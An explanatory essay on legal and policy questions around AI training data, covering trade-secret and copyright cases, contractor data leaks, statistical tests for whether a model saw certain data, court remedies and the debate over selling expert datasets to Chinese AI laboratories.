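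This test suits expert tasks and company records, because the material doesn't have to be original or well written. But keeping it secret is difficult, because a vendor that sells the same tasks to ten developers has to bind all ten to confidentiality. The EU and Britain apply much the same test, under rules from a 2016 EU directive. Those rules also let courts take goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret off the market. A model trained on stolen tasks seems to fit that description, if a court will treat a model as goods.

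Copyright protects original expression, but an American defendant can argue that its copying was *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court applied these factors to AI training for the first time. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts that the start-up Ross was building a search engine for court opinions to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then had a vendor, LegalEase, write about 25,000 training memos. LegalEase's writers took many of the questions in the memos from Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of the legal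 points in a case.

The court held that Ross's use of the headnotes wasn't fair use. It called the use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The case matters to buyers of training data because Ross lost even though its vendor, LegalEase, did the copying. However, Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions, so the court didn't have to decide when a customer is responsible for what its vendor does.

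Copyright does much less for ordinary company records, because it doesn't protect facts and a ledger contains almost nothing else. The EU and Britain also have a *database right*, which stops others from extracting a substantial part of a database if its maker invested heavily in collecting or checking the contents. But the EU's top court has ruled that money spent creating the data doesn't count towards that investment, so the right may not cover expert tasks. The EU also lets developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. Britain has no such exception for commercial use.

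To win a contract claim, the owner has to show that the defendant agreed to terms and broke them. The start-up hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn to predict which employees might quit. In 2022 an appeals court thought this probably wasn't a computer crime, because anyone could view the profiles. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment.

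A contract binds only the people who made it, so a rival that gets data from someone else's employee hasn't promised the owner anything. The owner can try to show that the rival interfered with the employee's contract, as Thomson Reuters also alleged against Ross. American copyright law can also override contracts. In 2024 a judge threw out X's contract claims against a company that copied public posts, because enforcing them would have given X something like a private copyright over its users' writing. The EU's top court, by contrast, ruled in 2015 that the airline Ryanair could restrict the use of its flight data by contract even if no other right protected the data.

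### Bartz v. Anthropic and the source of a copy

According to IP Update, Anthropic built up a library by downloading more than seven million books from pirate websites and by buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Three authors sued in 2024.

Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) quotes Judge William Alsup's summary of his June 2025 ruling. Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, because this only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, so whether Anthropic could lawfully hold a copy of a novel could depend on where it got that copy.

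In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup calls such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trains on the copies and immediately discards them. But he didn't decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the books. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, found for Meta in a similar case. Sidley points out that Chhabria treated the copying and the training as a single act, so the source of the copies mattered less.

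Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval on July 20, 2026. The main terms and the current position are as follows:

- The settlement covers 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* reports claims for 91.3% of them.
- Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. It doesn't have to withdraw any model.
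- The authors gave up only claims about what Anthropic did before August 25, 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs or future training, as AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* explains.
- The administrators of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement expected to send the first payments in the week of November 23, covering about 70% of each award. Anthropic's last instalment isn't due until September 2027.
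- Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

Anthropic paid less per book than Microsoft, which paid HarperCollins $5,000 a title for a three-year licence. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could legally have bought and scanned the books instead. At $20 a copy, 482,460 books would have cost under $10 million, plus the scanning, so a developer that compares these costs will buy its books next time.

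A bank's internal files aren't sold to the public like a $20 book, so a developer that wants them must make a deal with the bank or do without. Taking them would be harder to defend as fair use than copying a published novel, because American courts give more protection to unpublished work. *Bartz* is only one trial judge's decision about books, and Alsup didn't consider trade secrets.

### The argument over fair use

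The most important pending case combines lawsuits by authors, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein in New York has to decide whether the companies' training was fair use. On November 6 he accepted 56 outside briefs (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that a model learns from a work rather than reproducing it. Their supporters add that no developer could negotiate a licence for every article and book, and that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if they had to. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, cite President Trump as making this argument. Developers can also point to older uses that courts have allowed. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Matthew Sag complains that the trial judge in *Ross*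 never explained why training a search engine differs from running a plagiarism checker, which also copies whole texts without showing them to anyone.

Rights holders reply that the models compete with the works they were trained on, since a reader who gets a summary may not pay for the newspaper. The Copyright Alliance (2026) also argues that developers can get licences, because a market for them exists. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, which weakens the claim that licensing is impossible but doesn't show that a developer could license everything.

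Much depends on whether lost licence fees count as harm. Chhabria thought it circular to count them, since a developer owes a fee only if its use isn't fair. Alsup held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for AI training. The appeals court in *Ross* was more sympathetic to counting lost fees. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes for AI training is "rapidly developing". That article overstates the ruling by presenting it as a general rule for AI. Ross's product didn't generate text and competed directly with Westlaw, and the court stressed both facts. Stein's court is in a different circuit, so the decision doesn't bind him.

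Music publishers are testing another argument against Anthropic, over the lyrics of 499 songs. Anthropic says it had no particular need for these lyrics among the billions of works it trained on. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises their reply that a company with no need for a work has no good reason to copy it. On October 21 the judge seemed open to fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Separately, on November 4, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

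These cases affect a developer's data advantage indirectly. If training on published work is fair use, every developer can train on any book it can buy, so only secret material can give one an advantage over the others. If it isn't, published archives can also be an advantage, because richer developers can afford to license them and poorer ones can't.

### Contractors, brokers and copied answers

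An accountant who leaves a firm may take her skills but not the firm's files, and expert data can draw on both. She does nothing wrong by writing a training task from general experience, but if she uploads a former client's valuation model with the names changed, she has probably disclosed a trade secret, because the law protects the information and not just the document.

Two contractors allege that something like this happened at Mercor. Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like* reprints parts of a Wall Street Journal report on their April 2026 lawsuit. One says that project managers encouraged workers to use real data from their firms as long as they hid or slightly changed the source. He says reviewers called his work too short and vague when he wrote more cautiously. The other, a former Goldman Sachs employee, says he saw financial models that he suspected came from other companies.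 Mercor disputes the claims, and the second contractor's suspicion is weak evidence. But contractors do have an incentive to copy, since vendors pay for realistic work and copying is the easiest way to produce it.

A developer that trains on such a task without knowing where the task came from isn't liable under trade-secret law at first. It can become liable when the former employer sends a letter of complaint, because it then has reason to know the task's origin. It may have to choose between ignoring the letter and finding out which models it trained on the task.

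Scale AI's lawsuit against Mercor concerns plans and strategies rather than training data, which fits the idea that a vendor's knowledge of its customers can be worth more than its datasets. Claims Journal reports that Scale sued in September 2025, alleging that one of its managers, Eugene Ling, had copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while talking to Mercor about a job. Many were about one large customer, and Scale says Ling approached that customer for Mercor before leaving Scale. A Mercor co-founder replied that the company had never opened the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them. If that is true, Scale's case is much weaker, because Scale has to show that Mercor itself acquired or used the secrets, not just that a new employee had kept files from his old job.

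Brokers who sell staff messages have a stronger legal position, at least in America. An employer normally owns the copyright in emails that its staff write for work. It doesn't own the copyright in emails from customers and suppliers, and it may have promised to keep their contents secret. European and British data-protection law is a bigger obstacle. Spirit Airlines would have had much more trouble selling its chats if it had been European, because a company there needs a legal basis for reusing personal messages to train someone else's AI, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to what their employer wants.

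Distillation is the hardest case, because the copier takes answers that the developer sends out. Copyright offers little help, because the US Copyright Office refuses to register purely machine-made works, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position in March 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. Trade-secret law allows people to study a product they have lawful access to, but courts have sometimes objected when this is done on a large scale. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court said that making millions of automated requests to a public website could count as stealing a rival's secret database of insurance prices, even though each price was free to see. An AI developer could try the same argument about 16 million exchanges with a model. Computer-crime law might apply to someone who opens fake accounts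 after a ban. The clearest claim is breach of the terms of service, but the developer must find out who was behind the accounts and get them into a court.

### Testing whether a model has seen the data

The best evidence of misuse is usually a document. In *Ross*, the judge compared headnotes with the vendor's memos and found 2,243 headnotes that were too similar for coincidence. American courts can force a defendant to hand over such records, but a plaintiff needs grounds for a lawsuit first. European courts order much less disclosure. Jurcys and Fenwick note that some members of the European Parliament want to make up for this by presuming that a developer used a work unless the developer can show otherwise.

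A plaintiff without documents can try to get evidence from the model. *Membership inference* tests whether a model treats a text as one it has seen. The tester gives the model a passage of T tokens and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p

A model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar new text, so a low L suggests that the model was trained on the passage. But L is also low for predictable text, such as a standard letter from a bank, whether or not the model has seen it. The tester can partly correct for this by comparing L with the loss of a second model that never saw the passage.

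In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere tried several such tests on models whose training data was public. Most did barely better than guessing. Large models are usually trained on each text only once or a few times, which leaves a very faint trace. The team also found that some earlier tests had appeared to work because the texts in the training data were older than the texts outside it, and the tests had mostly detected that difference in date. In 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind used much stronger tests, which required training many comparison models. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, these tests still picked the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions.

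Expert tasks raise two further problems. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and their scores, so it may learn a lot from a stolen task without getting better at predicting the task's wording. Commercial developers also often don't let outsiders see the probabilities the test needs.

*Dataset inference* combines many faint traces. The owner splits its material at random, releases one part and keeps the other secret. If a suspect model does better on the released part, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two parts are otherwise alike. Suppose training improves the average score by δ standard deviations, and each part has n independent items. The difference, measured in standard errors, is then

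z = δ × √(n/2)

With an improvement of 0.1, ten items in each part give a z of 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from luck. A thousand items in each give 2.2, and two thousand give 3.2, a score that luck alone would produce less than once in 500 tries. In 2024, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Toronto used a version of this method to identify which parts of a public text collection had been used to train a set of models, without a false alarm. The main obstacle is getting a secret part that closely matches the published one. Few authors have a second set of books just like the first, but a vendor such as Mercor could easily hold back every tenth task from the start.

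An owner can also plant a marker in the data. A Kansas telephone company did this with fictitious entries in its directory, and four of them turned up in a rival's. That proved the copying, but the company still lost in the Supreme Court in 1991 (*Feist v. Rural*), because names and numbers are facts that copyright doesn't protect.

The owner of a dataset might invent 1,000 nonsense supplier codes, pick one at random and put it in the files. If a suspect model assigns that code a higher probability than any of the other 999, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the files, because a model that wasn't would do so only one time in 1,000. No other test here gives such an exact error rate. But a model may not learn a marker that it sees only once. Researchers at Imperial College London planted made-up sentences in the training data of a small model, and could reliably detect only long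 ones repeated about 1,000 times. A careful thief would delete any text repeated that often.

### What a positive result means

Suppose a test correctly flags 80% of models trained on misused data and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The probability that a flagged model was trained on misused data depends on what share of all the tested models were, so the 1% error rate does not make it 99%.

Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 models, five of which were trained on tasks stolen from it. The test flags four of those five and about ten of the other 995. Of the 14 flagged models, only four, or 29%, were trained on the stolen tasks. The table shows how this share changes with a test that wrongly flags fewer models but still catches 80% of those trained on stolen tasks.

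| Innocent models wrongly flagged | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

An American civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so 29% isn't enough. Other evidence can make up the difference. If p is the probability of guilt before the test, a positive result from the 1% test raises it above a half whenever

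0.8 × p > 0.01 × (1 − p)

This works out at p greater than about 1.2%. p would be far higher for a developer whose engineer had exchanged messages with the thieves, and at p = 50% a positive result makes guilt 99% likely. So the test is a poor way to search for thieves among many models, but it can be good evidence against a developer the owner already has reason to suspect. The owner should also report every test it ran, because someone who tries 100 tests on one innocent model can expect a false alarm.

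### What a court can order

The simplest remedy is money. In a trade-secret case, the owner can claim its losses and the thief's gains, or else a reasonable licence fee. The court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful. If the owner can prove only a licence fee F, the thief pays at most 3F, so theft costs less on average than a licence unless the owner wins more than one time in three. The thief risks paying much more if the court counts the profits of a successful model as gains, but the owner has to show how much of the profit came from its data. Mercor couldn't isolate the effect of its own tasks even with full control of the experiment, and a plaintiff would find it harder to isolate the effect of stolen data.

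Copyright owners can often avoid this problem by claiming *statutory damages*, which a court can set at up to $150,000 for each work without proof of loss. For the books in *Bartz*, the maximum would have been about $72 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled. But the owner must generally have registered the work before the copying began, which authors and publishers do routinely but companies don't do for their emails or spreadsheets.

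A court can also issue an *injunction*, an order to stop. In trade-secret cases it commonly lasts as long as the thief would have needed to get the same result honestly, so that it loses its head start. That rule works for a chemical formula, but it works poorly for training data that is useful for only months, because lawsuits can take years. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the appeals court upheld its victory only in 2026, years after Ross had gone out of business. A judge can act within weeks if the evidence is clear, but statistical tests on a model seldom provide clear evidence. If a developer bought stolen tasks without knowing they were stolen, a court can, in exceptional cases, let it keep using them for a fee.

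Deleting the data does little once training is over, because what the model learned stays in its weights. A model trained on stolen account reconciliations would still be able to reconcile accounts after the developer deleted every file. The order in *Bartz* to destroy the pirated books stops Anthropic from training on those copies again, but it doesn't change any existing model.

A court or regulator can therefore order the developer to delete the model as well. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures without proper consent. The models were small, and the company agreed to the terms. If only one dataset among thousands was misused, a judge would be more reluctant to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars and has millions of users.

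The cost of complying with a deletion order depends on when the developer used the stolen data. If stolen text went into pretraining, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch. If stolen expert tasks went into post-training, it could go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and redo the training from there, which is far cheaper. So a deletion order is most practical for the kind of data that vendors such as Mercor sell. The order would also have to cover later models trained on the first model's outputs, since they would keep abilities it gained from the stolen data.

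Developers might prefer *unlearning*, adjusting a model to remove what it learned from particular material. Current methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In 2024, researchers led by a team at Penn State tested models after unlearning and found that they retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. When the researchers compressed the same models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

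### Defendants in other countries

A country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so a developer can choose to train where the law suits it. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court gave Getty only a narrow win on trademarks.

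American trade-secret law reaches further. Because Hytera had shown its radios at American trade fairs, the appeals court let Motorola recover profits from sales around the world. Collecting the money was harder. In 2024 a judge banned Hytera from selling the radios anywhere and fined it $1 million a day for pursuing a rival case in China, but the appeals court soon suspended the order. Hytera had American customers and property to lose, but a Chinese developer with neither could ignore such a judgment, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American ones. European regulators have had the same trouble with an American company, Clearview AI. When the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 for collecting people's photographs, Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

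Blocking a product built with stolen data is no easier. The US International Trade Commission can ban imports made with stolen secrets, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power covers physical goods, not data sent over the internet. If a developer has published a model's weights, a court can order the developer to take them down but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

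## Whether training data should be sold to foreign rivals

A Chinese developer may not need to steal expert data, because American vendors will sell it some. No American rule bans all such sales, and in 2026 politicians and vendors began to argue about whether one should.

### What the vendors sell

In August, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is a market estimate, not a total of known contracts. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter account of the Forbes article by Roko's Basilisk, traces it to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives know what their own companies spend but would have to guess about the other four. EconoTimes adds that the figure covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for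 RL environments.

The known figures for individual vendors account for only part of the $500 million. According to Roko's Basilisk, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 2% of its second-quarter revenue came from Chinese laboratories. That is less than $12.3 million for the quarter, or under $50 million a year at that rate. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Together the two might supply a fifth of the total, which leaves about $400 million for other vendors. Surge AI could account for much of that, since its chief executive, Edwin Chen, has travelled to China to meet laboratory executives, but the company doesn't disclose its customers.

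Even if the estimate is right, it averages only $83 million per laboratory. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts spending on such data at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading AI laboratory.

On November 11 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation linking nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company, so the list doesn't show that all nine sold RL environments. The most specific evidence was data, reviewed by ChinaTalk, indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but didn't say what the employee bought.

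Mercor seems to want more of this business. Two people told Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, that the company has hired a manager for the region and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers. In early December, founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales, according to a Forbes report relayed by Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Brendan Foody of Mercor confirmed that the company had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 2% if Mercor's other business has grown faster than its Chinese sales.

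### The case for stopping the sales

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher (2026) observes that Moonshot needed both chips and training data to make Kimi K3, and that Washington has tried to restrict only the chips. Dagher argues that officials could use existing laws to stop the data sales.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is probably the best fit for restricting sales of training data. It covers software and technical information as well as goods, so emailing a file to Beijing can count as an export. The Commerce Department could add training data to its control list and require a licence for sales to China. It issued a similar rule in January 2025 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

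Commerce can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on its Entity List, which has included Zhipu since January 2025. An RL environment is software, so a vendor would probably need a licence to send one to Zhipu. Roko's Basilisk is therefore too sweeping when it says that no current rule prevents sales to Chinese laboratories.

The export rules may not cover a bank reconciliation that an accountant writes to train a model. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so the Commerce Department would have to argue that a training exercise fits this definition or write a new one. The rules also exempt anything published, so they would not cover an open dataset.

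The president could instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid deals with named companies. But that law exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on the exemption when they blocked a 2020 attempt to ban TikTok. A vendor could argue that the exemption also covers written tasks. The Treasury has long held that it doesn't cover works that don't exist yet, so a ban on custom orders would be easier to defend than a ban on ready-made datasets.

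A 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal data, including private messages, to companies based in China. A broker that sold a failed start-up's old office chats and emails to a Chinese developer would risk breaking this law unless the people in them could no longer be identified. The law doesn't affect training tasks about invented companies.

Some vendors that sell to China also have contracts with the US government, and Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican from Texas, wants the government to use its power as their customer. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes his demand that these vendors stop helping any "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company". Tencent has been on the Pentagon's list of such companies since January 2025, but some Chinese developers aren't on it. Congress imposed a similar condition in a 2023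 defence law, which requires firms that bid for certain Pentagon consulting work to certify that they don't also advise the Chinese government, or to show how they will manage the conflict.

McCaul's approach avoids the question of what counts as technology, but its effect depends on what each vendor would lose. Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes Surge AI's contracts with the US Army and Air Force as small. A vendor with small military contracts and $50 million of Chinese revenue might well give up the contracts to keep the revenue. Mercor, which won a federal contract in July, could choose to keep its contract instead.

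In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a statement Scale AI published on December 5, Fenkell (2026) says the company doesn't sell data to Chinese laboratories or train models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. He argues that a dataset contains the knowledge of the experts who wrote it and reveals the priorities of the developer that ordered it. He wants every supplier to the American military to adopt Scale's policy.

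There is some evidence that Scale is sincere, because it walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024, according to Roko's Basilisk. But Scale has a commercial interest in the rule it proposes. It competes with Mercor and Surge AI, is suing Mercor, and lost Google's business after Meta bought nearly half of Scale. A requirement to give up Chinese customers would cost Scale nothing and its competitors tens of millions of dollars. The statement also includes no measurement of how much American data has helped any Chinese model.

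### The case for allowing them

The sellers have said little in public. Mercor declined to comment to Forbes in August, AfterQuery and Surge AI said they don't disclose customers, and none of the four vendors in King's article replied to questions. Their case has to be put together from Foody's answers in December, the way the products work, and what other people have said in defense of the trade.

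Foody mainly argues that the sales are a tiny part of Mercor's business. Guancha also points to their small size, complaining that American politicians can't tolerate even a 2% share. Mercor could therefore survive without China, which if anything makes a ban easier to justify. But the share doesn't measure how much the customers gain. A set of tasks that sells for $2 million adds little to Mercor's revenue, yet it might save a Chinese developer months of work in finance or law.

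The share of revenue also understates what the sales are worth to a vendor. Mercor pays much of its gross revenue to the experts who do the work, whereas reselling an existing dataset costs almost nothing. If Mercor kept 30% of its revenue from most work and 90% from resold datasets (both margins are invented), Chinese customers who provided 2% of revenue, all for resold datasets, would provide about 6% of gross profit.

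Foody also denies that Mercor helps anyone copy the models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Vendors can sell a standard dataset to several customers without handing over anything that belongs to one of them, as Mercor does with its off-the-shelf tasks. This fairly answers the charge that they sell customers' secrets, but a vendor also learns from its custom projects which tasks are worth writing and how strictly to grade them, and it can use that knowledge in its standard products. Roko's Basilisk argues that a Chinese laboratory buying such a package skips months of trial and error that somebody else paid for. Even if the vendor breaks no promise, its American customers have paid for part of what their rivals buy.

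Sean Cai, the adviser on the data trade, told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest laboratories could afford to build their own networks of experts. The size of the harm depends on how many of a dataset's buyers are Chinese. Suppose a vendor spends $6 million on a set of tasks and needs six buyers at $1 million each to recover the cost. If three of the six are Chinese and a ban removes them, the other three must pay $2 million each, and a small American developer may drop out. If one is Chinese, the price rises by a fifth, to $1.2 million. The smaller effect seems more likely for a company like Mercor, which gets 1 or 2% of its revenue from China.

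A broader objection is that the government would have to decide which kinds of professional knowledge people may sell abroad. The United States already does this for weapons and nuclear technology, where an American can need permission to give a foreigner technical help, so Roko's Basilisk is wrong to say that no democracy has drawn such a line. But those are narrow fields with obvious dangers. A rule that covered accountants, lawyers and nurses would affect far more people, for a much less certain benefit.

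### China's own supply of experts

Roko's Basilisk also says that Chinese laboratories can't get this material anywhere else, but large Chinese companies now produce their own. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which recruit teachers, engineers, architects, writers and other professionals. An expert might show a model how to judge a company's profitability, draft legal advice or assign work to a software agent. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the results.

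They pay 100 to 500 yuan a task, or about $14 to $70, for work that can take hours. At Mercor's average rate of pay, a task that takes experts 13 hours costs about $1,100. The two kinds of task aren't equivalent, because Mercor's price would include the files, the grading rules and a second expert's review. Still, Chinese developers have access to professionals at much lower rates. The Chinese government also encourages the work. In June the National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in preparing data, including data for reinforcement learning.

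The market around these platforms is small but growing quickly. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's budget for the best data at one to two billion yuan a year, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. Investors have valued some vendors less than a year old at $2 billion or more, which only makes sense if they expect that budget to grow a lot. The best Chinese data is expensive, and a record of someone doing complex work across several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,400.

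These figures are hard to reconcile with Forbes's estimate that Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American vendors, which is more than Huxiu's figure for the entire high-end data budget. Huxiu's figure may leave out foreign purchases, in which case Chinese developers depend heavily on American vendors. Alternatively, much of the $500 million may go on ordinary labelling, or one of the estimates may be wrong. A ban would do far more damage in the first case than in the second.

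The poor quality of Chinese data is the best argument that a ban would hurt Chinese AI projects. Huxiu describes an order worth five million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, and the people doing the work were paid only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was carefully made and the other 95% was padding. Notes by bayesiansapien (2026) record that Chinese researchers spend a good deal of their own time building RL environments, and padding like this helps explain why.

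However, according to Huxiu, large developers now train models with and without each supplier's data and permanently exclude suppliers whose data doesn't help. A ban on American data would send more money to the suppliers that pass this test.

### Would a ban slow Chinese developers?

A Chinese developer that couldn't buy from an American vendor would use the fastest route left:

delay = time by the fastest remaining route − time by purchase

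Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer needs one month to buy a set of finance tasks and train on it. It would need two months if it got the tasks through a reseller in another country, three if it distilled a model that had learned from similar tasks, and six if it hired Chinese bankers to write tasks. Banning the sale would then delay the developer by one month, because it could use the reseller. The delay would be five months only if the American government also stopped the reseller and the distillation, and American developers have so far had great difficulty stopping distillation.

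Some of the alternatives are outside American control. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, has been doing more work for Chinese developers. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found that China and the United States already rely largely on separate data-labelling industries. The study covers data labelling in general, so American vendors may still matter for the most difficult expert work, but it suggests that Chinese developers could manage without them for most other labelling.

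A ban would also make theft more attractive, because stealing data saves developers much more when they cannot buy it. More developers might then risk getting caught.

Supporters of a ban often compare it to the controls on AI chips. In a report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies. The committee lists imported chipmaking machines and memory chips, restricted chips that Chinese companies rent through other countries, and abilities taken from American models, but not purchased training data.

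Chinese companies have found ways around the chip controls. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly. Others rent them abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), three unnamed people told Reuters that companies were hurrying to reserve foreign computing power before the United States tightened its rules. The controls still hinder Chinese developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the shortage of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis", with burdens that include the time laboratories' engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

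Controls on data would leak more easily, for the reasons in this table.

| | Advanced chips | Expert datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Getting another one | A factory has to make it | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| What one leak supplies | The computing power in one shipment | The whole dataset, for any number of developers |
| Making a substitute in China | Requires machines that very few companies can build | Requires experts, whom China has |
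| Useful life | Several years | Often months |

A foreign buyer who gets one smuggled copy of a dataset has all of it, whereas a buyer who gets one in ten of the chips it wanted has only a tenth of the computing power. If ten companies lawfully hold a dataset and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Expert tasks lose their value quickly, though, which would make a ban more effective. A file that reaches a Chinese developer a year late may teach its model very little. A thief or reseller also can't offer a vendor's continuing service, in which experts study where a customer's model fails and write new tasks for those failures. Custom orders also involve named people, payments and months of messages, all of which investigators can trace. A rule against custom work for Chinese laboratories would therefore be easier to enforce than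 one against selling finished files, and it would restrict the part of the trade that is hardest to replace.

The government could also limit a rule to dangerous subjects. Forbes reported that Tencent had drawn up a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Few people would lose much if American vendors had to refuse requests for data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could be used for harm as well as good. But ChinaTalk's investigation didn't establish that any reported sale covered those fields, and ChinaTalk also cautioned that training on ordinary coding doesn't necessarily make a model better at hacking.

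A general ban on selling training data to foreign rivals would probably gain the United States a few months in the fields where Chinese vendors are weakest, and less as those vendors improve. It would also cost American companies little. The choice depends largely on how valuable those months are and whether a ban would make Chinese vendors grow fast enough to cancel the gain.

### Rules so far

By December 5, 2026, the proposals had produced no American rule specific to expert data.

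| Measure | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau monitor the trade in training data | Hovde, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation | Proposed in September 2025 |
| Make vendors choose between government contracts and listed Chinese companies | McCaul | Demanded in August 2026 |
| Stop the sales under existing law | Dagher | Proposed in September 2026 |
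| Examine the sales in Congress | The House committees on China and Homeland Security | Recommended in November 2026, according to Fenkell |
| Refuse Chinese customers | Scale AI | Company policy |
| Limit the training data that leaves China | Chinese regulators | Reportedly under discussion |

Hovde's proposal is the most modest and would help with the others. Besides sales, it covers foreign investment in American data companies, which could give a competitor access to their data without buying it. The bureau could find out what vendors sell, to whom and for how much, so the government would no longer have to rely on an estimate that two entrepreneurs passed on to a magazine.

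Roko's Basilisk treats the Chinese discussions as proof that expert data is strategically important, but they fall short of proof. Regulators were considering the limits along with restrictions on foreign access to China's best models, and governments often restrict exports in response to another country's restrictions. Chinese limits would also do little immediate harm to American developers, who get most of their expert data from American vendors.

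## Security dangers of data theft and the defences against it

A ban on selling expert data abroad wouldn't stop anyone from stealing it, and theft can harm more than a vendor's sales. An intruder who can copy a dataset may also be able to change it. A foreign government can learn from the files what a developer plans to build, and someone could use a few of them to train a model in dangerous skills.

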